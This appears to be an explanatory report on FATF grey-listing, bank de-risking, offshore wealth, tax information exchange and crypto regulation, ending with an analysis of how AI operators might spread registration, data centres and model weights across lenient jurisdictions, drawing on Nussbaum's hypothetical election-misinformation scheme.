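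The list has had little time to reflect this change. All four countries added in 2026 were evaluated in 2024, before the fifth round of evaluations produced any reports. The new criteria measure a country's importance mostly by its banks. A poor territory that sells companies and nominee directors can do a lot of damage with hardly any banks, and FATF would have to deal with it through a nomination.

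Tom Keatinge of RUSI welcomed the attention to risk, but in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) he also called for "higher standards" for the international financial centres that continue to facilitate illicit flows. FATF has so far spared the poorest countries without asking more of the richest. The United States was far from meeting the thresholds for referral, despite its low rating for company ownership. Good police and bank supervisors can therefore keep a country off the list even if it is one of the easiest places to hide behind a company.

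FATF sometimes grey-lists its own members. It listed Türkiye, a G20 economy, from October 2021 to June 2024, and South Africa for more than two years. But in 2014, after Japan had left serious gaps in its laws for years, FATF issued only a public statement of concern, and the Japanese parliament passed the missing laws within five months. Smaller countries might reasonably ask why they did not get such a warning too.

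Russia has been the hardest case. It was on the first blacklist, came off in 2002 and joined FATF the following year. In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership. The suspension shut Russia out of meetings, but it is still bound by the standards and still belongs to the regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, citing its dealings with Iran and North Korea, which are both on the blacklist. FATF has put Russia on neither the blacklist nor the grey list. Russia did fairly well in its 2019 evaluation, so its ratings gave little basis for a referral, and a listing on other grounds would need a consensus that includes China and India.

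## How banks turn a listing into economic pressure

Governments fear a grey listing because of how foreign banks may respond, even though the listing itself carries no fine or trade ban. The evidence that banks respond strongly is weaker than this fear suggests. The best recent estimates show a modest fall in money flowing into listed countries, and other careful studies have found no measurable harm.

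### What a listing costs a bank

A London bank typically spends no more than £2,400 maintaining an account for a foreign bank. If the foreign bank is high-risk, closer checks can add £7,000 to £20,000. A British bank gave these figures to researchers, and *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) repeats them. Suppose the account earns the London bank £10,000 and costs £2,400 to maintain. The bank makes a profit of £7,600 without the extra checks. With them, the result ranges from a £600 profit to a £12,400 loss.

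The foreign bank can offer to pay more, which may be easy for a large bank. An extra £20,000 spread over 200,000 payments is 10 pence per payment, but a bank on a small island that sends only 2,000 payments would pay an extra £10 for each. Small countries are therefore likely to lose accounts even if their banks are no more dishonest than banks elsewhere.

The London bank must also consider fines. American regulators' penalties for laundering and sanctions failings peaked at about $15 billion in 2014, including $8.9 billion from BNP Paribas. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of a £100 million fine has an expected cost of £10,000, which is all the account earns.

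Collin and colleagues describe the bank's decision as a trade-off. Each extra check costs money but makes a fine less likely, so the bank adds checks until the combined cost of checks and expected fines is as low as possible. A listing raises the risk of a fine however much the bank checks. The bank responds by checking more, its total cost rises, and at some point it does better to close the account.

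National regulators reinforce this by passing FATF's list on to banks. FinCEN, for example, advises American banks to consider the risks of dealing with grey-listed countries, and a bank that ignored this advice would struggle to explain why after a scandal. Some of the reaction is automatic. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) explain in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, that many banks keep country-risk ratings in automated systems and typically update them only when FATF publishes its lists. A payment that used to go straight through may then have to wait for an employee to review it. A listed country can therefore face delays and higher fees without any banker deciding to punish it.

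### Morse's theory of market enforcement

The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process unofficial market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that it works only if banks and investors trust the organisation that rates countries, and the countries are competing for their money. A poor rating then changes what each bank thinks of a country and what it expects other banks to do. Banks move business elsewhere, which makes it more expensive for the government to ignore the standard.

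This pressure can change laws only if it reaches the government. Banks seldom ask for stricter regulation, and they have little commercial reason to question profitable customers. But when foreign banks start delaying their payments, local banks want their country off the list, so they lobby for the laws FATF has asked for. As Zerden notes, the government cannot lobby FATF to make the foreign banks stop, because FATF never ordered them to delay payments.

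The Philippines faced this pressure again after it had left the first blacklist. Lending by foreign banks hardly changed when FATF put the country on the grey list, but it fell sharply later, when FATF threatened a more serious listing. Money-transfer firms, which handle the earnings that Filipinos abroad send home, pressed for reform. In 2012 the country passed new legislation less than a month before an FATF meeting and moved to a milder category instead of a harsher one. In 2014 Afghanistan passed a special law just one day before a meeting.

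Morse tested the theory on laws against financing terrorism. In 2001, terrorist financing was a crime in fewer than ten countries. About 20 countries had a strong law against it in 2009, and more than 100 had one about six years later. FATF began publishing its current lists in 2010, early in this increase. In a talk at UCLA's Burkle Center, Morse said that after five years almost all listed countries had adopted a strong law, compared with only about 25 percent of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, acted more slowly than many listed countries. Morse also says listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. That figure presumably compares how quickly the two groups acted, since the shares after five years differ only about fourfold.

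This is strong evidence that listing gets laws passed, but weaker evidence that banks are the reason. A listed country usually had to pass the law to get off the list, so FATF and friendly governments were also pressing it to act. The best support for the banks' role is Morse's finding that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking acted fastest. But countries with large international banking sectors may also have more capable finance ministries, which could explain their speed.

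The test also does not show whether less dirty money moved as a result. Morse told the Burkle Center audience that terrorist attacks tend to decline after a country adopts a comprehensive law, but that this is only a correlation. A government worried about terrorism may pass the law and hire more police in the same year. There are no good data for testing the effect on money laundering.

### Section 311: cutting off a bank by law

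The United States can apply much stronger pressure on its own. Section 311 of the 2001 Patriot Act allows the Treasury to declare a foreign country, bank, type of account or class of transactions a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can then choose among five special measures. Four require American banks to keep records or collect information, such as who owns an account. The fifth restricts or forbids correspondent accounts in the United States, which can cut the target off from dollars. Unlike an FATF listing, which only informs American banks, a final rule under Section 311 is legally binding on them.

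FinCEN proposed shutting out Nauru's banks under Section 311. Nauru is a poor test of what FATF's list can do alone, because the island also faced this American threat.

The best-known target is Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau. In September 2005 the Treasury named it a primary money laundering concern, alleging that it had helped North Korean clients launder money and pass counterfeit dollars. Customers withdrew about a third of its deposits within days. Macau's government took over the bank's management and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. Banks elsewhere began dropping North Korean customers, although the Treasury had only proposed to cut off Banco Delta Asia and did not issue a final rule until March 2007.

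The Treasury could not easily undo the effect. In 2007 the United States agreed to let North Korea have the $25 million back as part of talks on its nuclear programme, but commercial banks would not handle the money, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank had to pass it to a bank in Russia.

Section 311 works quickly against a small bank with little political support. Using it against an ally would cause a diplomatic row, and cutting off a large economy would also hurt American firms. FATF's list lets Washington put some pressure on friendly countries without acting alone. According to Zerden, Morse counted at least 18 official US allies among the countries FATF had listed.

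### Payments and investment after a listing

The effect of a listing is hard to measure. FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may have been leaving anyway. Banks can also react before the listing, because FATF or a regional body usually publishes a critical evaluation a year or more earlier. A simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries therefore can't isolate the effect of listing. Three studies that tried to isolate it found that less money came into listed countries, although they disagree about how much less.

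Collin and colleagues counted monthly customer payments on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, for more than 200 countries and territories from January 2004 to August 2014. They compared each country's traffic while it was on a list with its traffic at other times, allowing for worldwide swings and the country's own trend. Listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, while the number they sent did not change consistently.

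The drop appeared even at the mildest level of listing, where FATF asked governments only to consider the information it had published. Payments from countries with weak controls fell more than payments from strictly regulated countries, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were acting from fear of fines. The data cover the number of payments, not their value, so some countries may have received fewer but larger ones.

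In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) examined investment and lending in 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used lasso, a statistical method, to pick the best predictors of capital flows from a long list of possible influences, such as US interest rates and credit ratings. With these predictors held constant, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP around a listing. In separate estimates, foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 percent of quarterly GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 percent, and other inflows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6 percent.

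Inflows dropped sharply at the time of listing and then rebounded, perhaps because investors overreacted before they knew how others would respond. Kida and Paetzold also asked whether the missing money had moved to informal channels. Such money should appear in the balance of payments as an unexplained discrepancy. The discrepancy rose slightly, but far too little to account for the whole decline.

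Lagarda and Verastegui used later data from 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed at some point. One of their methods resembles Kida and Paetzold's and averages the effect over a few quarters on either side of a listing. The other measures only the sudden change in the quarter when FATF published its decision. They estimated that a listing reduces bank and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with the second method giving the smaller figures. As a check, they randomly moved the listing dates to other FATF meetings 500 times, and the effect disappeared.

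The falls were about twice as large in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones. The results for money leaving the country are much less reliable. One of the paper's tables shows bank outflows rising when FATF publishes a listing, and another shows them falling.

When FATF removed a country from the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back. A bank that has closed an account has to repeat its checks before it can open a new one, and it may have no strong reason to do so. Morse pointed to a similar problem with Iran, where companies were not necessarily willing to return after governments eased sanctions.

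### A listing in dollars

In a country with a GDP of $10 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a quarter, a listing would reduce quarterly inflows by $33 million to $65 million based on Lagarda and Verastegui's range, or by $190 million based on Kida and Paetzold's estimate.

When FATF publishes a country's listing, capital inflows fall by 1.43 percent of quarterly GDP, or about $36 million. When FATF takes the country off the list, inflows rise by about 0.86 percent of quarterly GDP, or $22 million, which leaves them $14 million a quarter below their level before the listing.

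These sums are lost funding, and GDP would not fall by the same amount. A factory that cannot borrow from a foreign bank may borrow at home at a higher rate or put off buying a machine.

Lagarda and Verastegui also give a total annual effect of 0.65 to 1.1 percent of GDP, which for this country would be $65 million to $110 million. The total includes both the rise in money leaving and the fall in money arriving. It appears to be one quarter's loss expressed as a share of a full year's GDP. If the flows stayed at that level for the two or three years that many countries spend on the list, the loss would be several times larger, but neither method measures the effect for that long.

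### The case that listing does no harm

Two political scientists reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. They re-examined Morse's earlier finding that listing reduced bank inflows by about 15 percent between 2010 and 2015. Many countries had gaps in their economic statistics, so Morse's calculation included only 10 of the 47 listed countries. The two found that leaving out most of those statistics didn't change the result much, so they could include all 47 countries. With the full set, the estimated effect shrank to 2 or 3 percent and could easily have been due to chance. They also found no consistent fall in portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

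People who help banks check customers, when asked about FATF's lists, said they matter very little. A large bank may screen its customers against hundreds of lists, and FATF's are only two of them. Banks also buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist firms, and staff at those firms said FATF's lists carried no special weight in their risk scores. A standard questionnaire that banks use to check their correspondents has 107 questions, none of them about the lists.

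The critics call the threat of financial harm a "rational myth". They argue that governments change their laws because they believe in a punishment that seldom arrives, and that this obedience persuades everyone else the punishment is real. The evidence from banks is thin, just seven interviews and some earlier research, but it casts doubt on the idea that a listing triggers a reaction in most banks' computers.

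The two sides disagree partly because the critics mainly measured the total that a country owes to foreign banks, while Lagarda and Verastegui measured new money arriving each quarter. If the $10 billion economy owed foreign banks $3 billion, a shortfall of $36 million would reduce that debt by little more than 1 percent, which would be very hard to detect. In the critics' most careful test, the margin of error ran from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter. The test therefore cannot rule out Morse's 15 percent, let alone a fall of 1 or 2 percent.

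An average over several years on the list will hide most of a drop in inflows that lasts only a few quarters. Several older studies that found little or no effect used annual figures, which have the same weakness. Kida and Paetzold's much larger estimate may partly reflect the period they studied, which included the first blacklist, when FATF was openly threatening countermeasures.

The positive results are also open to doubt. Lagarda and Verastegui find statistically significant averages only when they allow for influences such as US interest rates. They see this as removing noise, but a sceptic could reply that the finding depends on which influences they chose. The sudden jump at publication is harder to dismiss this way.

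A listing probably reduces inflows to an emerging economy, by something like 1 to 3 percent of a quarter's GDP. A finance ministry would want to avoid a loss of that size, but it would not ruin the economy. Governments have probably changed more laws out of fear of being listed than because of the losses themselves.

### De-risking and its victims

Banks sometimes drop a whole class of customers because checking each one costs too much, a practice called de-risking. The US State Department, quoted by Zerden, defines it as banks ending or restricting business with categories of clients "to avoid, rather than manage, risk". In a 2014 survey of 298 banks in 127 countries, 31 percent said they had ended relationships because of the rising cost of compliance.

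The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, even though the value of payments rose. Anti-money-laundering rules are only one cause. After the financial crisis, regulators also made banks hold more capital, and many accounts in small countries had never earned the banks much. Grey-listing can account for only part of the decline, because banks have also left countries that were not on the list.

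Morse described the result in the Caribbean, where countries that once had four or five international banks now have one each. With no competitor, the remaining bank can charge more. In rare cases every foreign bank has left, as happened for a time in Vanuatu and Nauru.

Migrants and their families are among the people who suffer. A money-transfer company pools small sums from many customers and sends them abroad through a bank, so it cannot operate without a bank account. By the time Collin and colleagues wrote, large numbers of these companies in the United States, Britain and Australia had reportedly lost their accounts. Australia's financial intelligence agency found that remittances between Australia and Somalia, and between Australia and five Asian countries, declined in 2014 and 2015, and it blamed de-risking. Some senders presumably turned to alternatives such as informal dealers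 or friends carrying cash, which are harder for the authorities to watch.

Charities have the same difficulty, because the places that most need aid are often the ones banks consider riskiest. Aid organisations have reported that cautious banks make it harder to send money overseas. Grey-listing may also reduce official aid. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research linking it to lower development aid and less lending by international institutions, but the critics of Morse's work found that the link with World Bank aid disappeared when they used a stricter method.

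FATF did not intend any of this, and Morse doubts that its members foresaw it when they began the current lists in 2010. Since October 2022, FATF has said in its public statements that its standards do not envisage cutting off entire classes of customers. This advice does little to change banks' incentives, because regulators have fined banks billions of dollars for handling illicit money, while a bank that closes an honest charity's account usually loses only a small fee.

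Making individual checks cheaper is a more promising remedy. Companies now sell software that compares a foreign bank's payments with those expected from its business and its country's economy. If logging makes up 1 percent of a country's trade but one of its banks labels 70 percent of its payments as timber sales, the software can flag that bank. A correspondent could then keep serving the country's other banks. If such tools work well, banks will have less reason to shun whole countries, but that will also weaken the pressure FATF's list puts on governments.

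## Whether financial havens have shrunk

Governments have changed many laws under pressure from FATF and the banks, but a new law does not necessarily close a haven. Banks may ignore it, or they may open their records to foreign tax offices while drug traffickers launder as much as before. Whether laws have changed, whether secrecy has declined and whether illicit money has fallen are therefore separate questions.

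FATF's evaluations leave little doubt that laws have improved, and that they have improved much more than results have. Financial secrecy has clearly declined for residents of rich countries. Nobody knows whether criminals launder less money than they did in 1989.

The best data on secrecy come from a parallel campaign against tax evasion, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has pursued since the late 1990s. That campaign relies on anti-laundering rules, because a bank can tell a foreign tax office who owns an account only if it has made the customer checks those rules require. But success against evasion does not imply equal success against laundering, because a tax evader can declare an account, pay what is due and keep the rest, which a drug trafficker cannot do.

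### The bank treaties of 2009

In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The OECD named 42 havens that fell short. All of them agreed within five days, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over. Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year, but almost a third of these were with other havens, which did not help the countries losing tax revenue.

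Some customers looked for another haven. In recordings that became public in 2010, Liliane Bettencourt, one of France's richest people, discussed two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million with her wealth manager. France and Switzerland had recently agreed to share information, and the manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. The money went back to France after newspapers covered the tapes.

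*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tested whether other customers behaved the same way. It used confidential quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositors' country, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. The figures showed, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland before and after the French-Swiss agreement. The paper compared pairs of countries that had a treaty with pairs that did not, allowing for permanent differences between pairs and for worldwide swings such as the financial crisis.

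A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent. Companies own many of these deposits and have no reason to fear a treaty aimed at personal tax evasion. Johannesen and Zucman think it plausible that evaders owned half the money. If so, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22 percent, and most of their money stayed where it was.

The money that moved mostly went to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each extra treaty that a country signed with a haven raised its residents' deposits in havens it had no treaty with by 1.2 percent. The average OECD country had signed six, which would add about 7 percent to those deposits. Deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD standard, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19.

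The fall in deposits is better established than the shift to other havens. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax, did not change after a treaty, so a general decline in the havens that signed is unlikely to explain the fall. When Johannesen and Zucman also controlled for yearly changes in each haven and each depositor country, they still found a modest fall but could no longer detect the shift to other havens. Their data also leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' wealth in Swiss banks.

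### Why automatic exchange did more

Under the 2009 treaties, a tax office could ask another country only about a named taxpayer it already had good grounds to suspect, so France could not ask Switzerland for a list of all French account holders. The United States made only 894 requests from 2006 to 2010 under more than 80 treaties, about two per treaty per year. In 2008 a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

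Automatic exchange does not depend on suspicion. The United States started it with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 law that requires banks worldwide to report accounts held by US citizens or face penalties. More than 100 countries and territories have since adopted a similar system among themselves, the OECD's Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which began operating in 2017. If a German resident has an account in Singapore, it works like this:

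1. The bank in Singapore identifies the customer as a German tax resident and reports the account to Singapore's tax authority.
2. Singapore's tax authority sends the information to Germany, along with reports on other German residents.
3. The German tax office can compare the report with the customer's tax return.

The customer also has fewer places to go, since most large financial centres joined at about the same time.

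Automatic exchange looks no more effective than the treaties if judged by deposits alone. Casi, Spengel and Stage found that foreigners' deposits in havens fell by 11.5 percent, according to a summary by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group at the Paris School of Economics. Deposits in the United States, which has not joined the CRS, rose over the same period.

The larger change was in what tax offices knew. Around 2007, owners failed to report 90 to 95 percent of offshore financial wealth. The most detailed evidence of what followed comes from Denmark. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, by Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, matched all the reports from foreign banks with Danish residents' incomes, wealth and cross-border transfers. Danish residents now hide about 17 percent of their foreign financial wealth, according to *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues,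 2025). *Denmark's Tax Losses From Evasion Fell 70%, Study Says* (Pinner, 2024) attributes that 70 percent fall to losses from offshore evasion by individuals. Many account holders apparently left their money abroad and began to declare it.

### How much offshore wealth is still hidden

Economists estimate offshore wealth from a flaw in international statistics. Suppose a French resident owns American shares through a Swiss bank. American statisticians record the shares as a liability to a foreigner. French statisticians don't see the shares, and Swiss statisticians rightly leave them out because their owner isn't a Swiss resident. As a result, the world's countries together report more liabilities to foreigners than foreign assets, and most of the gap is wealth held through offshore banks.

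Faye and colleagues use this method to estimate that households held about $13 trillion offshore in 2023, roughly 10 percent of world GDP and about the same share as in 2001. The offshore industry has therefore kept pace with the world economy throughout the period of blacklists, treaties and automatic exchange. But holding money abroad is legal, and people do it for many reasons besides tax, so the total is a poor measure of how much is hidden.

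The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates the hidden part of offshore wealth by applying the Danish results worldwide. When a Danish household sends money to its own foreign account two years in a row, the account must exist, and the Danish tax office should receive a report on it. In about 30 percent of cases, no report arrived. The Observatory assumes that foreign banks fail to report 30 percent of offshore wealth everywhere, then makes three guesses about how much tax the owners evade.

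| Scenario | Untaxed part of the 30% that banks do not report | Untaxed part of the 70% that banks report | Untaxed share of all offshore wealth, 2022 | As a share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 15% | 1.8% |
| Central | 90% | 0% | 27% | 3.2% |
| High | 100% | 10% | 37% | 4.4% |

The central figure is about $3.2 trillion. It is a large improvement on 90 percent, but it relies heavily on one small, rich country with unusually good records. In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, Boas, Collin and colleagues used totals from 26 countries and found that the CRS covered 38 to 93 percent of offshore wealth in those with the most detailed data. Most of the improvement also came early. Oxfam (2026) puts untaxed offshore wealth at roughly 2 to 4 percent of world GDP since 2018, but has no figures after 2022.

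Account data leaked from an Isle of Man bank suggest how money escapes reporting to tax offices. In *When Bankers Become Informants*, Bomare and Collin (2025) found that the bank did not have to report 81 percent of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. Under the rules, that duty fell to smaller entities, such as the investment companies that held the money or the firms that managed them. Tax offices received reports on only half of the remaining 19 percent, so the bank's own reports covered less than a tenth of these customers' wealth, though some of the rest may have been reported by another route. Customers who faced a higher risk of exposure also tended to close their accounts before reporting began.

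### Where offshore wealth went

Switzerland managed almost half of the world's offshore wealth before the financial crisis and 22 percent in 2023. Over roughly the same period, Asian centres nearly doubled their share to 37 percent. Since 2001, Hong Kong's share has risen from 4 to 20 percent, Britain's from 8 to 20 percent, and America's from 2 to 10 percent. Some people probably moved money to escape scrutiny, but Asia also produced many new millionaires who may prefer a banker nearby. Faye and colleagues also warn that a banker in Zurich may manage money recorded at a subsidiary in Singapore.

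The United States is harder to excuse, because it receives a lot of information under FATCA and gives much less in return. When a company holds an account at an American bank, the bank does not have to tell foreign tax offices who owns the company. This matters most for Latin America. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) reports that Latin Americans keep about 44 percent of their offshore wealth in the United States. On paper, automatic exchange covers 76 percent of their offshore wealth, but it covers only 44 percent if American accounts remain largely secret.

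Many poorer countries receive no information because they have not joined the Common Reporting Standard. Joining is expensive, and members must meet strict data protection standards and send information as well as receive it. Automatic exchange misses 37 percent of the offshore wealth held by residents of sub-Saharan Africa and 48 percent for the Middle East and North Africa, but almost none for Europe. Residents of sub-Saharan Africa hold most of their offshore wealth in Switzerland and other European centres. A Swiss bank may therefore report its Danish customers every year but never its customers from a country outside the system. Godar and Vergara suggest that rich countries send information to the poorest ones without requiring any in return.

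Some owners moved their money into assets that the CRS did not cover, above all property. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* cites research suggesting that owners may have converted about a quarter of their offshore financial wealth into real estate. When an owner moves money from a Swiss account into a flat in Dubai, the bank no longer reports it each year. Estimates of untaxed financial wealth also exclude the flat, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

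### How much criminal money governments recover

Criminal money has no statistic like the gap in foreign assets. A bribe disguised as a consultant's fee looks like any other fee in national accounts. Researchers have to guess what each type of crime earns, subtract the criminals' costs and guess how much of the remainder needs laundering. They also disagree about whether to include tax evasion, and can count the same money several times as it moves between companies.

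The best-known modern estimate, made by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime in 2011, is that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 percent of world GDP. That falls within the range Michel Camdessus gave in 1998, but both estimates are rough and could be wrong despite agreeing. The UN office thought authorities probably seized or froze around 0.2 percent of the laundered money, or about $3 billion. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal profits.

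In a 2020 article, Ronald Pol, a researcher on anti-laundering policy, drew the harshest conclusion from such figures, asking whether anti-money-laundering was the world's least effective policy experiment. Pol estimated that it had an effect of less than 0.1 percent on criminal finances and that compliance cost more than a hundred times the sum recovered. The recovery rate is probably low even if the total is wrong. If the UN estimate were ten times too high, governments would still have recovered only about 2 percent.

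Defenders of the system reply that confiscation is only one of its aims. Bank records help police to solve the underlying crimes, and some people may never commit a fraud because they can't see how to spend the money. Seizure figures cannot measure either effect. They would also leave out most of what automatic exchange achieved in Denmark, where evaders declared money that nobody had confiscated.

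This is a fair objection to Pol's estimate of the overall effect, but it does not show that deterrence is large. The price of laundering would be a better test, because launderers should charge more as their work gets harder. However, evidence on prices comes mostly from scattered criminal cases. Governments recover very little criminal money, and it is still unknown whether they prevent much laundering.

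### Crypto firms outside the rules

Cryptocurrency gave launderers a way to move money across borders without a correspondent bank. In 2019, FATF extended its standards to exchanges and other firms that hold, swap or transfer crypto for customers. Countries must now license or register these firms, supervise them and make them check their customers, much as banks do.

Many countries have been slow to comply. By April 2025, assessors had examined 138 jurisdictions against the new rules and rated 40 largely compliant and 68 partially compliant. Most of the others, about a fifth of the total, were non-compliant, according to FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (2026).

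That report covers crypto firms that set up under one country's laws and serve customers in another. An exchange might register in a country with no crypto rules, keep no office there and sell to Nigerians or Britons over the internet. FATF requires the exchange's home country to license it. The customers' country may choose to require a licence too, but only 46 percent of jurisdictions apply their licensing rules to firms based abroad. If the home country is lax and the customers' country licenses only local firms, nobody supervises the exchange.

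Unlicensed exchanges often need a licensed one, for instance to turn crypto into ordinary money. Some pose as a private individual to open an account, then pass their own customers' transactions through it. The licensed exchange is then in much the same position as a New York bank whose customer is a Nauru shell bank. FATF also describes an investment fraud in which Nigerian investigators traced victims' money through intermediate addresses to offshore exchanges. One wallet linked to a global exchange held about $600 million when the investigators examined it.

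Governments can reach some of these firms. Regulators in the Cayman Islands and Abu Dhabi worked together on one case, cancelling a registration and imposing large penalties. Britain applied its rules to foreign firms that advertise to its residents, and its regulator has had more than 1,000 scam websites taken down. But websites are cheap to replace, so that number may be a better measure of effort than of results.

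Crypto has given criminals a new set of havens, but FATF's cases do not show how much of the money would otherwise have gone through banks. Some of the fraud may not have existed without crypto. The gaps are narrowing slowly. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF publishes targeted update on implementation of the FATF standards* (2026) reports some improvement since 2025, mainly in the number of countries that have assessed their risks. In the same July update, FATF (2026) still listed offshore firms, stablecoins and unhosted wallets as problems. Stablecoins are tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Owners control unhosted wallets themselves, so there is no firm to check the customer.

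### When a haven closed and when its business moved

Nauru's offshore banks, which depended on accounts abroad, closed. The island lost its licence fees but had few local jobs to protect. The banks' owners may have bought licences elsewhere, so the closures are weak evidence that the total number of shell banks fell by 400.

Swiss bank secrecy largely ended for European customers, although Switzerland had far more to lose than Nauru. FATCA threatened banks everywhere, so a Swiss bank that gave up secrecy was unlikely to lose its American customers to a bank in Singapore that kept it. Most rival centres then joined the CRS within a few years. Customers who paid their taxes could also stay, and Switzerland still has a large wealth management industry.

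The 2009 treaties lacked this breadth. Whenever one haven signed, some of its customers looked for another, which gave the remaining havens a reason to hold out. Holding out was easy because the G20 required only 12 treaties, so a haven could comply and still share nothing with about 200 countries. A complete network would have needed around 11,000 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman therefore favoured a single agreement covering all havens at once.

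The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* argues, however, that demanding unanimity at the outset lets those who profit from the existing system block any change, and that countries acting alone can prepare the way for a global agreement. FATCA supports this argument, since it was one country's law and came before the CRS. It also shows the risk, because the United States was powerful enough to demand information from everyone else and then stay out of the CRS.

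Broad membership does little if customers can avoid the rules by changing the paperwork. In 2005 the European Union arranged for Switzerland and several other havens to tax the interest that EU residents earned there, but the tax did not apply to accounts held through shell companies. Swiss deposits in Europeans' names promptly dropped, and Swiss deposits in the names of owners in other havens rose by a similar amount, so the money had probably stayed in Switzerland. The EU later closed this loophole.

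The haven's own authorities also need a reason to enforce the rules. German officials cannot easily audit a bank in Singapore, and Singapore's officials collect no extra tax if that bank reports its German customers properly. Penalties for breaking the CRS rules vary widely between countries, and the lowest is $762.

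## How AI operators can use permissive jurisdictions

A tax evader who uses a haven mainly has to move money, whereas an AI operator can move its company, computing and model separately. Each move lets the operator escape some rules, but others still apply because governments also base rules on where a company sells, which country it comes from and where its chips were made.

### What an operator can put abroad

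Legal registration is the cheapest part of an AI operation to move abroad. The host country's law then governs what the company must publish, who may run it and how much its owners have to pay if it fails. Someone with a $5 million claim against a foreign company with $10,000 in assets can win in court and still collect almost nothing. Registering abroad gives much less protection from rules based on where a company sells. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, as well as foreign companies whose systems' output is used there, though fines are harder to collect from a company with no staff or property in Europe.

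An operator can escape rules about what happens on a country's soil by moving its data centre abroad. If a government required a permit for large training runs, for example, a developer could train the model elsewhere. The new host country can inspect the data centre, tax it or cut off its power. American export controls still cover the most advanced AI chips, including those made in Taiwan, because their makers rely on American technology. A buyer may need a licence to resell them in a third country. If an American company runs the data centre, US courts can also order it to hand over data it stores there.

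An operator with a cloud account can use a foreign data centre without moving. Export controls fit this case badly because they were written mainly for shipments, and a rented chip doesn't cross a border. The country where the operator lives can still punish residents for what they do on foreign computers, but it first has to find out who they are.

A model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, are the hardest thing to keep in one place. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection and fits on a disk the size of a phone. A government can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but the order won't remove copies in countries that ignore it. In January 2025 the United States announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but a new administration dropped them that May, just before companies had to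 comply. Copyright and licence terms may still apply abroad, but they have little effect in a country that doesn't enforce them. Anyone who moves the weights still needs chips to run them.

### An election campaign run from five countries

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, compares AI with offshore finance and gives an example that combines several of these moves. A firm wants to use a text-generating model with no safeguards to sway an election in a neighbouring country, and to sell the resulting misinformation to one of the parties. The firm's own country may forbid this, so the firm splits up the work:

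- A holding company in Bermuda runs the model.
- It licenses the model from a firm in Ireland.
- It buys training data from a country with little online privacy protection.
- It leases a data centre in Brazil.
- It sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey.

Officials in Bermuda would see a company with some contracts, and officials in Guernsey would see income from abroad. Brazil could inspect the data centre, but it would find a paying tenant producing text about another country's politics. Ireland has more power over the scheme, because the Irish firm must follow EU law and can end the licence. But the firm may not know what its customer is doing, and a customer that already holds the weights could keep using them after the licence ends.

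The neighbouring country suffers the harm but has no authority over any of the five. It does have authority over the buyer, a political party. Parties have known leaders and usually have to account for their spending, so a court could fine the party or prosecute its officials. The firm's managers still live in their own country, which could also prosecute them if it learned of the scheme. The split protects the firm better if the buyer is a foreign state, or if there is no buyer and the operator is interfering for its own reasons.

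Nussbaum also points to shipping, where owners register a large share of the world's ships in small countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid strict rules on safety and working conditions. Nussbaum argues that software will be even harder to control than huge ships that anyone can track. But ships have to enter ports, where other governments can inspect and detain them whatever flag they fly. Governments can also put pressure on foreign AI services that have customers in their countries, as most of these services have customers somewhere. OpenAI, an American company, cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy for a time in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to it.

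This control works best on large firms with a reputation to protect. Nussbaum acknowledged that such firms owned the most effective systems in 2023, but expected models to become smaller and cheaper and to spread to less careful operators. The essay is a forecast based on an analogy, and it names no AI company that had already split itself up in this way.

### Why governments compete over AI rules

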